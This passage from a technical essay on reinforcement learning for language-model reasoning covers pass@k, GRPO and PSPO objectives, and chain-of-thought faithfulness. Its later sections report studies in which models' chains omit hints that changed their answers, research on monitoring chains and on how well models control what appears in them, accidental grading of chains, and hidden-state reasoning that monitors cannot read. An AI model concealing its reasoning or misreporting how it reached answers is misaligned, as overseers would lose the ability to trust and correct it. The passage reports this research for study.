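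Setlur and Kumar offer a way to reconcile the two results, arguing that when training combines token budgets below about 8,000, a narrow set of problems and rewards of 1 or 0, it tends only to sharpen existing abilities. Yue and colleagues' run, with 2,000 problems and a limit of 8,192 tokens, roughly fits that description, while ProRL used more varied problems and trained for longer.

Constructed tasks provide cleaner evidence because the experimenter can make sure that the base model has no existing solution for training to make more likely. On the star-shaped graphs of Prakash and Buvanesh, a model that had never found a correct path learned to do so once the training data included easier graphs. Sun, Cao and colleagues also trained models on tasks the models had never solved, and concluded that reinforcement learning can discover something new, "but only when trained wisely". One change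 that helped was rewarding partial success. Both experiments show that training can overcome a base model's failures, but ordinary training with a reward for the final answer didn't do so without changes like these.

### The easiest problems gain most

An average score doesn't show which problems improved, so *Learning to Solve Hard Problems in RL for LLMs* (Noukhovitch, 2026) split the 30 problems of AIME 2025 by how often Olmo 3 7B, an open model, solved them before reinforcement learning on mathematics. The paper classified problems the model failed in all 32 attempts as hard and divided the rest evenly into medium and easy, with average success rates of 3.8% and 22.7%. Most of the improvement came from the easy group. After training, the model still failed most of the hard problems in all 32 attempts.

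He calls this the Matthew effect, after the biblical saying that those who have will be given more. Failing 32 times doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem, since a model with a 5% success rate would fail all 32 attempts 19% of the time. But if the model had already had a low success rate, rather than none, on many of the hard problems, it should have improved on more of them.

The effect is roughly what one would expect from the training objective. Under REINFORCE, the strength of a problem's update is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's success rate on that problem. This is nearly five times as large at 22.7% as at 3.8%. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) found this pattern on training problems. If the model had solved a problem in one to six of eight rollouts, its success rate was 16 to 18 points higher the next time the problem came up. At the two extremes, the gain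 was only 2 to 5 points.

Noukhovitch proposes a method called Never Give Up to keep the model learning on hard problems, and applies it to mathematics and programming. However, *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) found that learning hard problems can widen the range of problems a model can solve but makes it forget some easy ones. Its explanation is that training hardly changes the model's internal representations, so the model relies on features it already has. Forgetting was worst in the areas where the model had trained most, which may be why some benchmarks show a wider range of solvable problems after training and others a narrower one.

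### Which errors GRPO removes

*Beyond Sharpening* (Fan, 2026) addresses the question by examining the errors that training removes. Fan measures four accuracies for the same model: one attempt at sampling temperature 1.0, one attempt at 0.6 (temperatures below 1 make likely tokens even more likely), a majority vote over 16 attempts, and pass@16. The gaps between these accuracies divide the model's errors into four layers.

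The table shows the layers for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on MATH-500, as percentages of all attempts at temperature 1.0, before and after 150 steps of GRPO.

| Source of the error | What would remove it | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | A lower temperature | 12.7 | 4.3 |
| Correct answer is the most common, but not certain | A majority vote | 16.5 | 11.1 |
| Correct answer appears, but a wrong one is more common | Knowing which answer is correct | 15.6 | 16.8 |
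| Correct answer never appears in 16 attempts | Information from outside the model | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| Total | | 61.2 | 48.6 |

The whole improvement came from removing errors that a developer could also have removed without training, by changing the sampler or taking a vote. The rise in the third layer is only about six problems from one training run, so it is weak evidence that GRPO makes correct minority answers less likely. On a harder set of competition problems, pass@16 fell from 56.7% to 53.7%, which is consistent with this effect.

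In two other models, GRPO mostly corrected faults in how the models produced their answers. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B went from 9.4% to 63.4% on MATH-500 in 25 steps, mainly because it stopped repeating the question in a loop. A distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 gained 1.0 to 5.5 points, but nearly all of the gain disappeared when Fan forced the original distilled model to answer at the length limit. Short training can therefore raise a benchmark score by correcting such faults, with little change in reasoning.

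### The reward for agreement

Fan traces the sharpening to the objective. Let $q(a)$ be the probability that a rollout ends in answer $a$, and let $a^*$ be the correct answer, so that pass@1 is $q(a^*)$. The Brier score, a standard measure of how good a probabilistic forecast is, equals $2q(a^*) - \sum_a q(a)^2$. Rearranging gives

$$\text{pass@}1 = \tfrac12\,\text{Brier} + \tfrac12\sum_a q(a)^2.$$

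The last sum is the probability that two independent rollouts give the same answer. It rises whenever the model concentrates probability on one answer, whether that answer is right or wrong.

Suppose a model can't distinguish two kinds of problem, and the correct answer is A for 70% of them and B for the other 30%. Always answering A gives a pass@1 of 0.70, while a mixed policy that answers A 70% of the time and B 30% gives 0.58. Training on pass@1 therefore favours always answering A, and a model that does so never solves a B problem. The mixed policy has the better average Brier score, 0.58 against 0.40 (higher is better here), and with 16 attempts it solves almost every problem.

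The identity is exact, but it doesn't prove that GRPO harms minority answers. On a single problem, always giving the correct answer optimizes both pass@1 and the Brier score. Even if the correct answer has a probability of 15% and a wrong one has 50%, an update on that problem raises the probability of the correct answer and lowers that of the wrong one. Any harm has to come from updates on other problems, through shared parameters. Fan argues that this happens because the correct answer is already the most common one on most problems, so the combined update mainly teaches the model to concentrate probability on its most common answer.

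Fan's remedy, Proper Scoring Policy Optimization (PSPO), subtracts from each rollout's reward the share of the other rollouts in its group that gave the same answer. It does this for the first 80% of training, then gradually restores the ordinary reward. In the counting problem, where the correct answer is 46, PSPO's first stage compares with a leave-one-out baseline as follows:

| Answers in a group of four | Usual advantages | PSPO advantages |
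|---|---|---|
| 46 once, 52 three times | +1 for 46, −1/3 for 52 | +2 for 46, −2/3 for 52 |
| 46 three times, 52 once | +1/3 for 46, −1 for 52 | 0 for both |
| 52 three times, 47 once | 0 for both | −1/3 for 52, +1 for 47 |

PSPO puts more weight on a rare correct answer and less on a problem the model usually solves. It also trains the model on groups in which every rollout fails, but only by moving it away from the common wrong answer. In the last row, it reinforces 47, which is also wrong.

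Fan has so far tested PSPO only in simulations with five possible answers per problem. The table gives success rates at temperature 0.6 and then pass@16 for two of the simulated settings. MaxRL is the maximum-likelihood method that divides by the mean reward.

| Method | Problems can't be told apart | Differences are slow to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58.0 / 81.7 | 57.8 / 83.1 |
| GRPO | 64.4 / 64.5 | 78.1 / 86.6 |
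| MaxRL, 8 rollouts | 62.6 / 71.8 | 79.4 / 96.1 |
| PSPO, first stage throughout | 56.6 / 90.3 | 77.9 / 97.8 |
| PSPO, both stages | 64.2 / 70.8 | 78.8 / 95.8 |

These results support the claim that the objective affects how many minority answers survive. They don't show that PSPO is the best choice, since MaxRL scored slightly higher than two-stage PSPO on both measures in the second setting. The simulation also assumes that models learn to concentrate faster than they learn to distinguish problems, and Fan leaves testing this in large models to future experiments. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) proposes the simpler safeguard of keeping the model close to its original probabilities on problems it rarely solves and sharpening it only on the rest.

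### The first success

Training requires a correct rollout whatever the objective. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) tested what determines whether a model starts to learn a skill, using networks of 1.3 to 85 million parameters. Across 910 runs with different optimisers, learning rates and versions of GRPO, the best predictor was the number of groups of attempts that contained a success, which did better than the total number of problems or attempts. A KL penalty raised the number of successful groups needed by about half, and a lower learning rate doubled or tripled it. Model size made no detectable difference.

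The starting model matters because it determines how soon those successes occur. A developer can also supply them. In a simulation in *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO reached 99.1% on easy problems and 0% on hard ones. Adding hints during training raised the result on hard problems to 99.5%, although the method accepted only about seven guided solutions per run.

So few were enough because the simulated problems shared the same difficult decisions. Real problems may have fewer of these in common. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, training on a teacher's solutions to a set of problems raised the success rate on those problems from 12% to 59%, but didn't help with similar ones. When the model found its own first successes on 60 of 353 hard training problems, its success rate on those 60 rose from 10% to 28%, but its success rates on the other 293 and on the held-out problems didn't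 change.

### From small models to open conjectures

Most of these experiments are tiny by current standards. The longest run Yue and colleagues did themselves used about 460,000 rollouts and Fan's main run used about 38,000, whereas Reflection used over 100 million to train Beam. Small runs can show how an objective behaves, but they are weak evidence of what a model learns from hundreds of times as many attempts on far more varied problems.

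The most important difference is probably whether skills carry over between problems. Suppose a long proof requires 100 decisions, and a base model makes each one correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. It would succeed about once in 5 billion attempts, so a success would almost certainly not appear in a pass@1024 test or in reinforcement learning on that problem. On shorter problems with ten decisions of the same kind, the model would succeed about 11% of the time, which is enough to learn from. If training on those problems raised its accuracy on each decision to 98%, it would complete the long proof about 13% of the time.

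Training only made the model more reliable at decisions it already usually got right, but in any pass@k test with a practical number of samples, it would appear to have gained a new ability. Training can therefore both sharpen single steps and extend the range of problems a model can solve, provided that the same kinds of decision recur. *What Outcome RL Buys* found that training on hard problems did not improve performance on similar ones, which is a reason to doubt this, though its training set was small.

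In 2026, AI systems proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. Their training data can't have contained those proofs, so these systems can do more than reproduce solutions they have seen. The proofs don't settle whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or concentrates existing ones, because they also depend on pre-training, fine-tuning and often a great deal of search at the time of use. Pass@k comparisons address that question more directly by testing one model before and after a single stage of training.

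In competitive programming, training and search can both contribute to a result. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together raised a 30-billion-parameter model's score from 130 to 291 points on the problems of the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics. A search procedure that repeatedly generates, tests and refines solutions then raised the score to 468, adding more points than training had. A system built on a much larger model, whose specialised training used only fine-tuning, scored 535.4 at the 2026 olympiad, ahead of the best human contestant's 498.27. To measure how much reinforcement learning contributed to a new proof, a developer would have to run the model from before that training with the same search and budget.

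## What a reward on the answer leaves open about the chain

Pass@k and the success rate both ignore how a model reached its answer, and so does the outcome reward. A chain can be false, unreadable or unrelated to the computation behind the answer and still earn a 1. The objective makes this explicit if we split each response into a chain $z$ and an answer $a$:

$$J = \sum_z \pi(z \mid x) \sum_a \pi(a \mid x, z)\, R(a).$$

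The reward depends only on the answer $a$. If two chains lead to the correct answer with the same probability, moving probability from one to the other leaves $J$ unchanged. In the counting problem, a chain that correctly subtracts the 6 multiples of 15 and a chain that wrongly claims 33 + 19 = 46 both earn a reward of 1.

Different policies can also earn the same reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites the example of a game-playing agent rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Training could not correct this, because both strategies earned the same reward.

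### What decides between equally rewarded chains

The starting model strongly influences which correct chain training favors. Suppose a model can write three chains for a problem, one readable and correct, one unreadable and correct, and one wrong. If each chain has its own adjustable score, the expected policy-gradient update to that score is $\pi(z)\,(R - V)$, where $\pi(z)$ is the chain's probability, $R$ is 1 if the chain is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and $V$ is the success rate. With starting probabilities of 30%, 10% and 60%, the updates are +0.18, +0.06 and −0.24. The readable chain's score rises three times as much as the unreadable one's, only because the model samples the readable chain three times as often. The table shows the probabilities once the success rate has reached 90%, and compares them with those of the best policy under a KL penalty. That policy keeps the original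 3:1 ratio between the two correct chains.

| Chain | Before training | Policy gradient | Best policy under a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable, correct | 30% | 80% | 67.5% |
| Unreadable, correct | 10% | 10% | 22.5% |
| Wrong | 60% | 10% | 10% |

If the unreadable chain had been the more common one at the start, it would have reached 80% instead. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, studies this kind of rich-get-richer effect. The group focuses on the properties a model has when heavy reinforcement learning begins, since these may determine which pattern of reasoning becomes dominant.

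A length penalty also favors the shorter of two chains that would otherwise earn the same reward. If the penalty is 0.00002 per token, a chain that is 1,000 tokens shorter earns an extra 0.02, whether the model dropped repetition or switched to abbreviations that only it can decode.

The reward constrains the chain when the model needs the chain to answer correctly. On a hard problem, $\pi(a \mid x, z)$ is high for the correct answer only if $z$ contains intermediate results that the model can use, though a person need not be able to read them. If the model would give the same answer after any chain, the reward doesn't constrain the text at all. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence for both situations. Reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well, but models also often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

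### Measuring the pressure on a trait

The effect of the reward on any trait of a chain, such as mixing languages, has a simple form in an idealised update. Let $q$ be the share of rollouts on a problem that have the trait, and let $p_1$ and $p_0$ be the success rates with and without it. If one update multiplies the probability of each rollout by $1 + \eta(R - V)$, the share changes by

$$\Delta q = \eta \operatorname{Cov}(\text{trait}, R) = \eta\, q(1-q)(p_1 - p_0).$$

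If a trait appears in 20% of rollouts, and rollouts succeed 55% of the time with it and 50% without it, then with $\eta = 0.5$ the trait's share rises from 20% to 20.4%. As with single tokens, the share rises whether or not the trait causes the success.

Real training adds length penalties, clipping and parameters that all problems share, so a trait can spread for reasons this formula leaves out. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. The paper tests the framework on several reinforcement learning pipelines and models. The aim is to identify which pressures make misaligned traits more common, so that developers can address the cause. According to the paper, discussion of how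 such traits spread now relies mostly on qualitative arguments.

### Whether the chain explains the answer

A chain is faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its answer. Researchers can't read that process directly from the network, so they introduce a known influence and check whether the chain mentions it. In a hint test, they ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that points to one of the options. If the model switches to that option when given the hint, the hint probably influenced its answer, and a faithful chain should mention the hint.

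Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, ran such a test on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. When a cue changed the answer, DeepSeek-R1 described its influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Anthropic's 2025 experiments were less encouraging. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), they used six types of hint on MMLU and on GPQA's science questions, and found faithfulness rates as low as 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

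R1 scored 59% in one test and 39% in the other, so a faithfulness rate depends on the hints used as well as the model. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) also finds that faithfulness depends on how a cue reaches the model. These percentages are for models from early 2025, so they are weak evidence about current ones.

In Anthropic's experiments, reinforcement learning on outcomes improved faithfulness only modestly before the gains levelled off. That fits an objective that neither rewards nor penalises an honest account of the reasoning. Chua and Evans also found evidence suggesting that training with reward models makes responses less faithful. This may be because people dislike reading that an answer was copied from a suggestion, and a reward model is trained on their preferences. A verifier that checks only the answer doesn't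 score whether the response discloses the copying.

The data for *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) show that an outcome reward can completely fail to distinguish a chain that reports what changed the answer from one that omits it. The experimenters added a hint saying that the user thought a certain option was the answer but wasn't sure. That option was always correct. They kept the cases in which the model was wrong without the hint and right with it, and in which the chain never mentioned the hint. This last condition excluded only three cases. In training, every case they kept would have earned the full reward, even though the chain omitted the hint that had changed the answer.

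However, a chain that omits the hint can still be accurate otherwise. A model might use a hint to decide which option to check first and then find a valid argument for it. Hint tests also tend to use short questions on which the model may not need its chain, so a low score is weaker evidence about long tasks, where the model needs the chain to hold intermediate results.

More recent work often focuses instead on whether someone reading the chain can detect misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* introduces tests of this and examines how the results change with reinforcement learning, longer thinking and more pre-training. OpenAI says that monitoring chains can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs, but that researchers worry this advantage is fragile.

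OpenAI has also measured controllability, meaning how well a model can control what appears in its chain. Low controllability helps monitoring because such a model would be less able to keep something out of the text. Larger models had somewhat more control, but control fell when models thought for longer. During reinforcement learning of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on mathematics, the controllability score dropped by more than a factor of ten. Outcome training therefore changed the chain in a way the reward didn't specify, probably making it easier to monitor. But a model with little control over its chain can still leave things out, so this result doesn't show that the chains were faithful.

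### Changes in readability

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which mixed English and Chinese in its chains, is the best-known example of a model becoming less readable under an outcome reward. In OpenAI's o3, some unusual terms almost never appeared in the chains at the start of reinforcement learning but became much more common as training continued.

Such habits can spread by accident, as when GRPO gave positive credit to the stray Korean text in Lou and colleagues' geometry example. They can also spread because they help. DeepSeek-AI's language reward slightly lowered performance, which is consistent with mixed languages having been useful to the model, though any second objective can draw training away from the first.

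The size of a reward for consistent language determines how much accuracy a developer gives up. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, and a model succeeds 85% of the time with mixed languages and 80% of the time in English only. A bonus of 0.1 for English raises the average reward for English-only reasoning to 0.90, compared with 0.85 for mixed languages, so the best policy gives up five points of accuracy for a consistent language. Nonsense in English also earns the same bonus as sound reasoning in English.

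### Rewarding the content of the chain

A language bonus is a mild way of rewarding the chain itself. Process reward models go further by scoring each step, and a developer can also have a language model grade the whole transcript. A grader that sees the chain can reject a wrong step such as "33 + 19 = 46" even when the final answer is correct. However, researchers have found that rewarding the content of a chain can make it less informative about what the model is doing.

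OpenAI's policy in 2026 is therefore to avoid grading chains during reinforcement learning. The software must remove the chain from everything the graders read, and this has failed at more than one company. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that graders had access to the chains in some of the training of recent OpenAI models, and that Anthropic accidentally graded chains while training Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that the error affected about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and was at least the second independent incident at Anthropic.

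OpenAI found no clear reduction in how well its models' chains can be monitored, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed. The finding is reassuring about these incidents, but it doesn't establish that grading chains is safe. A grader that can see the chain may still base its score mostly on the answer, so the pressure on the chain could have been weak. OpenAI expects that enough pressure would make chains harder to monitor, and has kept its policy.

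### Reasoning without text

Some models carry out intermediate reasoning in hidden states, the lists of numbers a network computes internally, and write only the answer as text. Each hidden state feeds directly into the next step:

$$h_t = f_\theta(x, h_1, \dots, h_{t-1}).$$

This can replace dozens of tokens with a few steps. It also leaves no text to check in a hint test, score for a language bonus or show to a human monitor.

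The policy gradient becomes harder to apply too. REINFORCE raises the log-probability of each sampled choice, but a hidden state doesn't come from a list of tokens with known probabilities. If the computation is deterministic, every attempt at a problem also follows the same hidden path, so there are no alternative lines of reasoning to compare. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via a Surrogate Policy* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes Surrogate Latent Policy Optimization (SLPO), which deals with both problems.

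For variety, SLPO uses dropout, which switches off a random 10% of selected units in the network and so gives a slightly different hidden state on each pass. For a probability, it runs each step four times with different dropout, calculates the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of the results, and treats the state $h$ in the rollout as a draw from a bell curve with that mean and variance. In one dimension, the gradient of the log-density with respect to the mean is

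$$\frac{\partial \log \tilde\pi(h)}{\partial \mu} = \frac{h - \mu}{\sigma^2}.$$

If the four passes give 0.8, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.2, the mean is 1.0 and the variance 0.02. For a rollout whose state was 1.2, the gradient is 0.2/0.02 = 10. A positive advantage moves the mean towards 1.2 and a negative one moves it away. RLOO or GRPO can supply the advantage as usual.

The bell curve only approximates the true distribution of hidden states. You et al. prove that the update is close to the true policy gradient if the two distributions respond similarly to changes in the parameters, but that condition may not hold. A developer could in principle avoid the approximation by differentiating the answer's log-probability back through the hidden states, which gives an unbiased gradient because the dropout noise doesn't depend on the parameters. The lack of a probability for each hidden step therefore makes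 reinforcement learning harder but still possible.

SLPO also trains the model to decide when to stop. After each hidden state, an added output gives the probability $\rho_t$ of stopping there if the model has not stopped earlier. The overall probability of stopping at step $t$ is therefore $\rho_t$ times the probability of not having stopped earlier. Before reinforcement learning, the model tries to answer after each number of steps from 3 to 12, and the added output learns from which answers are correct.

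You et al. applied SLPO to two existing hidden-state models, COCONUT and CODI, each in two sizes (124 million and about 1 billion parameters), and tested them on three sets of school arithmetic problems. Pass@8 and pass@16 rose for all 12 combinations of model, size and problem set, by up to 12 points. Average accuracy on a single attempt rose by only 0.07 to 2.72 points. The table compares the larger CODI model with a model of the same size that was fine-tuned to write its reasoning as text. Accuracy is in per cent, and length is in hidden steps or tokens.

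| Method | GSM8K | GSM-Hard | MultiArith | Average | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODI | 55.22 | 12.82 | 95.52 | 54.59 | 6.00 |
| CODI with SLPO | 55.27 | 13.20 | 96.38 | 54.95 | 5.79 |
| Written chain | 54.10 | 15.66 | 99.32 | 56.31 | 24.46 |

The hidden-state model used about a quarter as many steps as the written chain and scored slightly higher on GSM8K, but the written chain was more accurate on average. Learning when to stop didn't always save computation. After SLPO, the smaller CODI model used 11.74 of its 12 permitted steps, almost twice its original six, and gained 0.07 points. Some of the other gains may also come from the higher limit on steps. Harder problems tended to receive more steps, with a modest correlation of 0.26 on the test problems.

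In a separate experiment, each hidden step was an average of the model's token representations, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. With a 3-billion-parameter model, SLPO scored 32.5% on the AMC 2023 competition problems but only 3.3% on AIME 2025. The much larger DeepSeek-R1-Zero had scored far higher on the previous year's AIME, using written chains.
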